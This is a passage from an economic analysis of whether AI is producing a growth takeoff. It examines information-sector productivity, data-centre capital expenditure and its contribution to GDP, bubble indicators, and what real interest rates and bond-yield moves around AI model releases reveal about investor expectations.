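The clearest acceleration so far is in the information sector, which covers publishing (including software), broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's productivity was already growing quickly, by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the acceleration is six percentage points.

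The sector employs only 1.8 percent of American workers. If it produces about 5 percent of output, those six points add roughly 0.3 points to national growth. They also overstate the gain in efficiency, because building more data centres raises output per worker even if each one is no more efficient than the last. And because much of what the data centres sell is AI, the sector's growth, like that of chip factories in the 1990s, is evidence of how fast the technology is being produced but little evidence of what its customers are gaining.

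Gains elsewhere look patchy. The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (February 2026) used a Harberger-style curve to show that productivity growth since 2022 was stronger than before the pandemic but less broadly based. Gains were uneven even within the leading sectors. In information, the contribution had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing and publishing. In professional services, gains were concentrated in computer systems design and a miscellaneous group of business services.

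Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but the Kansas City Fed concludes that AI use explains little of the change in which industries drive national growth. In July, the Dallas Fed reported a similar link between productivity growth and an industry's exposure to AI. Productivity in three fast-growing sectors had risen by 3.7 percent a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy.

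A correlation between industries' AI use and their growth rates is weak evidence that AI is speeding them up, because some exposed industries grew quickly long before they had AI. The information sector would have contributed to such a correlation in most years since 2010. A better test, following Stiroh's approach, is to measure AI use at the start of a period and then check whether growth increased more in the industries that used AI most than in the others.

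On present evidence, the pattern resembles the early computer revival, with the industries that make the technology and a few closely related ones speeding up first. This fits gradual diffusion and the run-up to a fast takeoff about equally well. It also fits a slow takeoff, but not much beyond the first year. If a slow takeoff is under way, insurance, banking, law and administrative services should speed up too during 2027 and 2028, and the quarterly industry figures would show this about four months after each quarter ends.

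### Booms and shifting weights

Business cycles also move industries together. When demand recovers, firms in almost every industry get more output from staff they had kept on, so both the share of industries speeding up and the correlation between them rise. Acceleration in 50 of 60 industries in the year after a recession would therefore be weak evidence about AI.

Timing helps to distinguish an AI-driven speedup from an ordinary recovery. Stiroh points out that most productivity revivals since the Second World War began as the economy left a recession, whereas the one in the 1990s began well into an expansion. The type of industry also helps, because a recovery normally lifts construction and factories at least as much as offices, while AI should lift offices first. The gap between office industries and physical ones is therefore a better signal than the number of industries speeding up.

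A financial boom is harder to rule out, because it can speed up some of the same industries as AI. McKinsey estimated that the soaring stock market explained half of the productivity jump in securities trading in the late 1990s. Almost half of the jump in general retail came from customers choosing more expensive goods, which McKinsey's experts attributed mainly to growing wealth and confidence. An AI investment boom could likewise raise productivity at banks and brokers in 2027, even if AI did none of their work.

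The other trap can make progress look smaller than it is. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that when an industry's productivity grows fast, its products get cheaper, and if customers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, its share of spending shrinks. Industries with slow productivity growth then make up a larger share and pull the national average down. This is called the *Baumol effect*, and it is how the bottleneck argument shows up in spending figures.

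Suppose AI raises productivity by 10 percent a year in half of the economy and the other half never improves. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the fast half's share of spending, relative to the slow half's, falls with the square root of its relative price:

| Year | Fast half's share of spending | National productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 38% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 28% | 2.8% |
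| 30 | 19% | 1.9% |

National growth falls by more than half, although no industry has slowed. The Harberger coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.45, so growth also seems to be becoming concentrated in fewer industries. This would happen much sooner at takeoff speeds. If productivity in the fast half doubled every year, its share would fall to 15 percent within five years.

AI itself has not yet shrunk as a share of the economy, because spending on it has grown rapidly even as its price has collapsed. Ordinary office services are more likely to shrink first. If AI made accounting very cheap, for example, people would probably not want ten times as many accounts, so accounting's share of the economy would fall even as its productivity rose sharply.

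Economists can check this by calculating national growth twice, once with each industry's current share and once with the shares from a fixed starting year. In the example, the fixed-share figure stays at 5 percent, and the widening gap between the two figures measures the Baumol effect. Relative prices give a quicker check. If legal and accounting fees fell by 10 percent a year relative to the price of home repairs and nursing care, AI would probably be transforming office work, even if national productivity growth had barely moved.

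## Investment in data centres, chips and power

Running AI takes data centres, power equipment, cooling systems and specialised chips, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). Companies have to pay for these before they can sell what AI does, so capital expenditure should rise before output does. That makes it one of the few economic series that could give early warning of a takeoff. But capital expenditure reflects what managers expect AI to earn, and in some earlier booms managers expected far too much.

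### The size of the boom

Five American companies do most of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses company filings to compare their capital expenditure with American GDP and private fixed investment. Private fixed investment is what businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment, software and housing. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts from June.

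| Year | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Relative to GDP | Relative to private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

These shares are approximate. The companies report worldwide spending, and their totals include things like Amazon's warehouses but leave out smaller owners of data centres, such as CoreWeave and xAI.

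Spending has since run ahead of the June forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. With the June figure for Oracle, the total is about $795 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

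Wachter and Wachter estimate that spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, so AI spending is already well above that level. AI capital is also growing much faster than the railways did. American railway track grew by 7.5 percent a year, from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890. The five companies' stock of capital will grow by about 60 percent in 2026 if a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Electric motors also spread slowly, taking decades to reach factories across America.

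None of these booms led to a takeoff. Output per person in the United States rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or only 1.7 percent a year. A surge in investment is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff, although the present surge is faster than any earlier one in this comparison.

### What the spending adds to GDP

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau raised its first estimate of 3.4 percent mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it had thought. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the stronger investment to AI construction and software. The revision will probably also raise the first estimate of the quarter's productivity growth, 3.6 percent,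 which relied on the lower GDP figure.

Growth was already lopsided in the first estimate. Business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, Wiseman reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Within that, investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4 percent and investment in software rose 9.6 percent, both at annual rates.

Much of this equipment comes from abroad, which limits how much it adds to American GDP:

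GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company buys a server for $100 and $70 of that pays for imported parts, investment rises by $100 and imports by $70, so GDP rises by only $30. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes $70 of work that people did in other countries, not because imports reduce American production.

American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and many of the finished servers arrive from Mexico and Vietnam, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They estimate that technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Over the first nine months of 2025, the net contribution was about a fifth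 of all growth.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI investment has added to growth, partly because they treat imports differently. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".

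AI investment has clearly contributed more to growth in 2026. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) combined spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusted it for trade. They estimate that AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent annualised growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment accounted for half of growth over the year to the second quarter, before subtracting imports.

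These sums do not show what would have happened without AI, because some of the builders, electricians and savings that now go into data centres would otherwise have gone into houses, factories and offices. This weakens Van Nieuwerburgh's claim, made to Columbia Business School, that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers".

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff uses world output, where imports cancel out because a chip made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP. Even so, the five companies' spending will rise by only roughly $400 billion in 2026, about 0.3 percent of a world economy of some $120 trillion. The growth in a takeoff would have to come from the work AI does in data centres, because building them cannot produce a takeoff by itself.

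### How Wachter and Wachter infer a jump in productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to estimate how productive companies expect AI to be. They assume a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth just covers its cost. Investors require a return of 15 percent a year, and the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so each dollar of it has to earn 40 cents a year. If companies suddenly buy much more without accepting a lower return, they must think the equipment has become more productive.

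In the model, the AI sector's output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where K is its capital and z is its productivity. Capital has diminishing returns, and the return on the last dollar invested depends only on the ratio of K to z. If z rises by a factor of m, companies therefore want m times as much capital.

To find m, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At a depreciation rate of 25 percent, this implies that the companies owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, they will have spent $2,452 billion. This has to pay for replacing a quarter of the original capital in the first year, expanding the stock from $620 billion to m times that amount, and replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

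2,452 = 155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m

Solving this gives m = 2.69. For total investment I, initial capital K₀ and depreciation rate δ, the general formula is:

m = (I/K₀ + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

The sector's output rises by a factor of 2.7 once companies have bought the extra equipment. With the old equipment, it would rise by a factor of only 1.9, the same as TFP.

The AI sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 raises GDP by about 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

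| Scenario | Probability | Gain in GDP by 2030 | Average gain per year, 2024–30 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: no further jump | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| "Singularity": two more | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

Only the 5 percent comes from the investment data. The larger gains depend on the assumed coin tosses, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Taken at face value, the spending implies gradual diffusion. Even the highest scenario, combined with the 19 percent growth they expect without AI, would not quite double the economy in seven years, though most of the gain would come near the end.

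Some of the assumptions have only a modest effect on m. No company had given official guidance for 2027, but if spending that year only matched the 2026 forecast, m would still be 2.4. If equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25, m is 2.2. The definition of the AI sector matters more. If half of the $155 billion had nothing to do with AI, and the companies kept spending the same amount on those other things every year, m would rise to 4.4. But the AI sector would also be half as large to begin with, so the gain in GDP would still be about 5 percent, which makes that estimate more robust than the 2.7 for m.

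The assumption about when the jump happened is harder to defend. Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending as a response to a jump before 2024. If companies are partly building for better AI they expect later, the jump so far is smaller than they estimate. The calculation also treats every dollar as real investment, although some of the money has gone on higher prices for the same equipment.

The inference also requires managers to be right, and the model's numbers offer a check. Since capital earns a third of the sector's income, each dollar of equipment that has to earn 40 cents a year must help produce $1.20 of output. The extra $1.05 trillion of capital should produce about $1.26 trillion of extra output a year once it is fully in use. At its recent growth rate, Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI GDP would pass that level in 2027, but the measure includes research and training, which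 may never pay for themselves.

### Why companies might build too much

Suppose one data centre costs $100 and will certainly bring in $120. Another also costs $100, but has a 90 percent chance of bringing in $70 and a 10 percent chance of bringing in $570. Both bring in $120 on average, so a company that cared only about averages would build either. The first is a bet on steady demand, while the second could be a bet on a takeoff. Total spending does not show which bet companies are making, even if their expectations are correct on average.

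Competition can also push spending too high. If five companies each build enough capacity for 40 percent of the market, together they build twice as much as customers need. Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and the implied productivity factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company seems to expect a large jump, but they cannot all win the same customers.

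Railways are the usual example of a boom that overbuilt but still benefited the country. Companies eventually abandoned about 63 percent of American track, but Wachter and Wachter point out that this happened decades later, after cars and motorways had taken the traffic. AI equipment doesn't last that long. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. If demand arrived ten years late, most of today's chips would no longer be useful, unlike a railway.

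However, a crash would not show that AI had failed, because investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that goes on to raise output. Productivity kept growing quickly for several years after the boom in computer buying ended in 2000.

### Telling justified spending from a bubble

The clearest test is how much revenue each dollar of equipment brings in. Carpinelli and her colleagues calculate this for a rack of 72 Nvidia AI chips. The rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power supply, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, so a rack in constant use would pay for itself within a year.

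That leaves a large margin for error. At Wachter and Wachter's figure of 40 cents per dollar, the rack has to earn $1.8 million a year plus running costs, or $2 million in total. At the lower rent, its owner would break even if customers used it only 30 percent of the time, or if they used it constantly at a price 70 percent lower. The real margin is smaller, because large customers negotiate discounts and cloud companies have other costs, such as software and security. Rents also tend to fall as better chips arrive.

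The figures to watch are utilisation (the share of the time that paying customers use the equipment) and the rent that chips earn as they age. In a bubble, both should fall soon after new capacity opens. So far demand looks strong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, that revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48 percent, and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply.

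Some cloud customers are AI developers spending their investors' money. A data centre can be full and profitable while the developers renting it lose money, in which case demand would last only as long as investors kept funding them. Revenue from people and firms that use AI for their own work is better evidence of lasting demand.

Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capital expenditure, is easier to find but also easier to misread. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together, it fell to $62 billion in the year to September, 70 percent less than a year earlier. But weak cash flow is normal during rapid expansion, even when the investments are profitable. Suppose a company spends $100, $200 and $400 in successive years, and each dollar brings in 50 cents a year for the following four years. Every investment eventually returns twice what was spent, yet in the third year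 the company takes in $150 and spends $400. It would be a bad sign if cash flow failed to recover after spending levelled off.

Companies that run short of cash have to borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that debt will pay for a growing share of AI investment and warns that the boom depends on AI firms meeting high expectations for earnings. Borrowing makes a sudden stop in investment more likely, because lenders can stop lending even while the data centres are busy. In July, Bazilian argued in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (2026) that it was still unclear how fully companies would use the equipment, whether lenders would keep lending, and whether the new sites would get electricity.

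### Chip prices and electricity

Computer prices fell for decades until the AI boom. In the third quarter of 2026, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026). If prices rose at that rate for a year, an 84 percent increase in spending would buy only 63 percent more equipment. Carollo and colleagues find that memory and software prices have also risen, by enough to raise headline inflation.

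Soto and colleagues suggest following South Korean export prices for memory chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Rising prices show that demand is growing faster than factories can expand, but a bubble would also raise prices. Falling prices are more informative. They mean that supply is catching up if shipments keep growing, or that demand is weakening if shipments fall too.

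Electricity limits how quickly companies can expand. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI capital in their three scenarios would need 141, 380 and 1,020 gigawatts of power after 2030, assuming $12.5 billion of capital per gigawatt. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the highest estimate they cite, the figures fall to 44, 119 and 319 gigawatts. The United States now uses about 500 gigawatts on average, so even the lower figure for the largest scenario is nearly two-thirds of the country's current use, although some of the data centres would be abroad. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so a takeoff that needed this much electricity would show up early in orders for generating equipment and requests for grid connections.

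Delays can make strong demand look weak. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Chip prices and rents can help distinguish delays from weak demand, because they should stay high if companies are waiting for power or buildings and fall if customers have lost interest. Soto and colleagues also recommend comparing capital expenditure with data centre construction, which comes first because companies need a building before they can install servers.

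A fast takeoff might not need much more electricity. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a data centre could do three times as much work next year with the same chips and power. If AI research suddenly sped up these improvements, electricity statistics would not show it.

### Whether the spending spreads

AI is taking up a growing share of American investment while much of the rest shrinks. Baker notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. In February, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reported a similar finding by the consultancy Pantheon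 Macroeconomics.

Data centres probably caused part of this, since businesses in several regions say they cannot find construction workers. But deportations have also reduced the number of workers, and higher mortgage rates have hurt housing. AI borrowing may have helped push those rates up, though Baker doubts it explains most of the rise.

A slow takeoff would require total investment to grow, not just AI's share of it. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the country's private capital is worth about 2.6 times its yearly output and that 7 percent of this capital wears out each year. For the capital stock to grow by 18.9 percent a year, fast enough to double in four years, investment would have to be about two-thirds of GDP. It was about 18 percent in both 2022 and 2024. Technology that gets more output from each machine, as electric motors did in the 1920s, would lower the requirement, but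 investment would almost certainly still have to rise far above its present share.

The spending should also spread to other equipment. If AI made office work abundant, physical work would become the bottleneck, and companies would have good reason to buy robots, build automated factories and add power plants. Orders for industrial machinery would accelerate along with orders for chips. Spending has not yet spread this way in Baker's figures.

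| | Gradual diffusion | Slow takeoff | Year before a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure | Levels off or falls within a few years | Outgrows GDP for years | High, but may not be accelerating |
| Revenue per dollar invested | Falls if companies have overbuilt | Holds up as spending grows | May be low if developers keep their best systems for research |
| Chip rents | Fall as supply catches up | Stay high, even for older chips | Stay high if research needs more computing |
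| Electricity demand | Grows, then slows | Grows as fast as the grid allows | Follows existing plans |
| Robots, factories and power plants | No general boom | Orders accelerate across the economy | No clear change |

Current spending could be the start of a slow takeoff, a build-up of computers for a fast one, or an expensive stage of gradual diffusion, as the telecommunications boom was. A slow takeoff would become considerably more likely if AI capital expenditure passed 5 percent of GDP, customers kept the new equipment busy at prices that covered its cost, and orders for other machinery began to rise.

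If spending and chip rental prices both collapsed in 2027, a slow takeoff in the next few years would become much less likely. The collapse would be weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because the chips would still exist and surviving AI developers could rent them cheaply for research.

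## What interest rates and share prices reveal about expectations

Capital expenditure shows what the managers of a few companies expect from AI. Bond and share prices depend on the expectations of millions of investors, most of whom have no connection to the AI industry. These prices can change within minutes of an announcement. If investors saw a takeoff coming, interest rates might move years before output did.

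### Why the prospect of riches raises interest rates

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them then than it does now. If many people expect this, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. People who doubt they will be alive in ten years also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction also raises rates.

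The rate that matters is the real one, after subtracting expected inflation. The US government sells inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The *yield* on these bonds, meaning the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and holds to the end, is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. The standard formula for that rate is:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v + m

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, v is the variance of that growth, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The variance term is negative because people who are unsure how much they will have tend to save more as a precaution.

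The table assumes that impatience is 1 percent and that growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in ordinary times and 10 in a takeoff.

| | Real rate, γ = 1 | Real rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Growth of 2%, 1% yearly chance of extinction | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Growth of 15% | 15.5% | 29.0% |

The bottom right figure, for example, is 1 + (2 × 15) − 2 = 29 percent, where the 2 percentage points subtracted are ½ × 4 × 0.10². In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is about as fast, but the return to capital reaches only 8.3 percent, partly because their model leaves out households' decisions about saving.

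The formula is much better at predicting large changes than levels. In ordinary times it gives a real rate of 3 to 5 percent, but the 30-year real rate was below zero as recently as March 2022.

### The argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

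The argument needs evidence that expected growth really does raise interest rates, which earlier studies had struggled to find. The paper that grew out of the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. It also uses professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, with similar results. The June 2026 version still finds that real rates are higher where people expect more growth and where growth turns out faster, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

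This evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size in a takeoff, because none of these countries has grown at close to 15 percent a year for a decade. The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this shows that investors do not confidently expect growth of 10 or 30 percent any time soon. He also said that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in interest rates, which have moved by more than three points since the pandemic for other reasons. The gain that Wachter and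 Wachter infer from AI capital expenditure, about 0.8 points of growth a year, would be even harder to detect.

### How much a possible takeoff should move rates

The 15 percent row in the table assumes that everyone knows the takeoff is coming. If investors only think it possible, rates rise much less. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of a takeoff before a bond matures. After a takeoff, the bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them, because they would be either very rich or dead. But there is still an 80 percent chance that the payment will keep its usual worth, so the bond should lose at most 20 percent of its value.

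If p is the chance of a takeoff before the bond matures in T years, the largest possible rise in its yield is −ln(1 − p)/T:

| Chance of takeoff before the bond matures | Largest rise, 10-year rate | Largest rise, 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

By 3 December 2026, the 10-year real interest rate had reached 2.93 percent and the 30-year real rate 3.31 percent, according to *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a market report from the Chinese financial news service Yicai. Both rates were 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. If AI were the only reason for the rise, and investors had initially ruled out a takeoff, they would now have to believe there was at least a 12 percent chance of one within ten years and at least a 40 percent chance within thirty.

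Current interest rates are compatible with a substantial chance of an AI takeoff over several decades. They are much harder to reconcile with the view, common in San Francisco, that a takeoff will very probably come in the next few years. Rates do not give an estimate of what investors believe about takeoff, however, because AI is not the only thing that affects them.

### Why long-term yields rose in 2026

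In August, the yield on ordinary 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007 (Richmond 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*). By 3 December it was 5.42 percent. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh read rising yields as a sign of a strong economy (Campbell 2026, *Warsh*). Economists and investors have also attributed the rise to inflation, monetary policy, government deficits and borrowing by AI companies.

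Inflation has been above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target for five years (Roytburg, 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*), and the war with Iran has made it harder to bring down. But the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, is only 2.1 percentage points at both 10 and 30 years. So long-term yields are high because real rates are high.

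Monetary policy explains part of this. In September, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its first increase in three years (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). Analysts expect another increase in December. But a central bank influences short-term rates most, and the December yields imply real rates that are highest in the long term, at roughly 2.8 percent for the next two years, 3.0 percent for the eight years after that, and 3.5 percent for the following twenty.

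That leaves deficits and AI borrowing. *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed* (Campbell, 2026) describes how technology companies' bonds now compete with long-term government bonds for the same buyers. Halperin also thinks this borrowing is probably pushing up rates, and mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion.

Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributes higher yields to the government's deficit rather than the AI buildout. In the technology boom around 2000, American companies outside finance borrowed more than they saved. In early 2026, these companies as a group were still saving more than they borrowed, while the government was borrowing heavily. However, those figures stop in March, and AI companies' spending has since grown much faster than their cash flow.

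AI shares fell in November after the midterm elections because investors feared stricter rules for data centres. Two-year and ten-year yields fell too, but the implied rate for the decade that begins ten years from now did not. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that deficits are keeping long-term rates high. One reader replied that a fall in share prices does not change how much AI companies plan to borrow. The objection is fair, and a single week is little evidence, but deficits still look like the larger cause of high long-term rates and AI borrowing a smaller one.

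Even if AI borrowing were the main cause of the rise in interest rates, the rise would add little to what capital expenditure already shows. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates whether or not the data centres turn out to be worth building. A rise would be useful evidence only if it came from households saving less because they expect to be rich, and so far nobody has shown such a rise.

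### What happens to yields when new AI models appear

Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of these problems by looking only at periods around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. The formula implies that yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

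To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields moved around them. In another test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction, to account for releases clustering together. They also sorted releases by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later.

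The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. These probabilities are adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Random dates, 3 weeks either side | Random dates, 6 weeks either side | Shifted data, 3 weeks either side | Shifted data, 6 weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
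| 13 that moved forecasts later | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The falls are concentrated around releases that made AI progress look faster, as we would expect if AI news caused them. But the result is weaker over the longer period, and leaving out certain combinations of two or three releases makes it statistically insignificant.

The investment firm PIMCO found the same pattern with a simpler method in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. The real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 release days, although it rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023. If that rate normally moves by 0.06 points a day, 43 ordinary days would change it by about 0.4 points in either direction, so a fall of one point is probably not luck.

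### Why good news about AI might lower rates

According to the formula, yields fell because investors expected less growth or thought an extreme event less likely. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. An extreme event means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

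Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to believe at the start, in 2022, that the yearly chance of extinction or utopia was at least 2.9 percent, which is hard to believe when the whole 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent. Ordinary bonds also gained value relative to inflation-linked bonds paying out on the same date, whereas a change in the chance of extinction should affect both equally.

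In a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go to owners of shares and other risky assets. People who rely on wages expect AI to make their work less valuable, so they save more and put much of that money into safe bonds.

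Chow and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that wealthy people influence asset prices the most, so even if only a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save would push rates up. This argument works if the elite is confident of its gains and can borrow against them. If the gains are uncertain, or lenders will not accept them as security, Maresca's result is possible.

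Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that the developer keeps to itself. Maresca's mechanism would produce this pattern, since downloadable models should spread the gains from AI more widely, but the number of releases is small.

There are other possible reasons for interest rates to fall while expected growth rises. Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy households richer, and because they save a larger share of their income, demand for safe investments increases. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

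An earlier model of Maresca's, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives the opposite result. It assumes that when AI takes over people's work, each household controls a share of the AI workers that depends on its wealth at the time. Households therefore compete to be as rich as possible before then, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. Households accept lower profits from productive capital because owning it also increases their future share of the AI workers, and lenders presumably want high interest for giving up that benefit.

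The two models make different assumptions about who will benefit, and neither is absurd. Anyone who wants to treat a change in rates as evidence of a takeoff first has to know which assumption is closer to the truth. If an expected takeoff could either raise or lower rates, a one-point rise is much weaker evidence than Chow and his co-authors suppose.

Another problem is that economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them, and extra money would matter less. But if it produced treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save as much as they could to buy them.

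### Investors may simply be wrong

Investors have a weak incentive to correct prices that don't reflect a coming takeoff. Someone who expects one can bet against long-term bonds, but the profit is useful only if other investors change their minds before the takeoff arrives. Afterwards, the investor would either be dead or be so rich that the extra money hardly matters. Chow and colleagues estimate that if investors were wrong, traders could make at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market, so betting early could still be very profitable if opinion changed gradually.

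An episode in February 2026 suggests that investors may not have thought very hard about AI. Share prices fell after the research firm Citrini published a fictional essay, written as if in June 2028, in which AI destroys office jobs and consumer spending collapses. Halperin sees the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if the essay caused it, which the timing alone cannot prove, many investors were reacting to a possibility they could have considered long before.

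### Why share prices are harder to read

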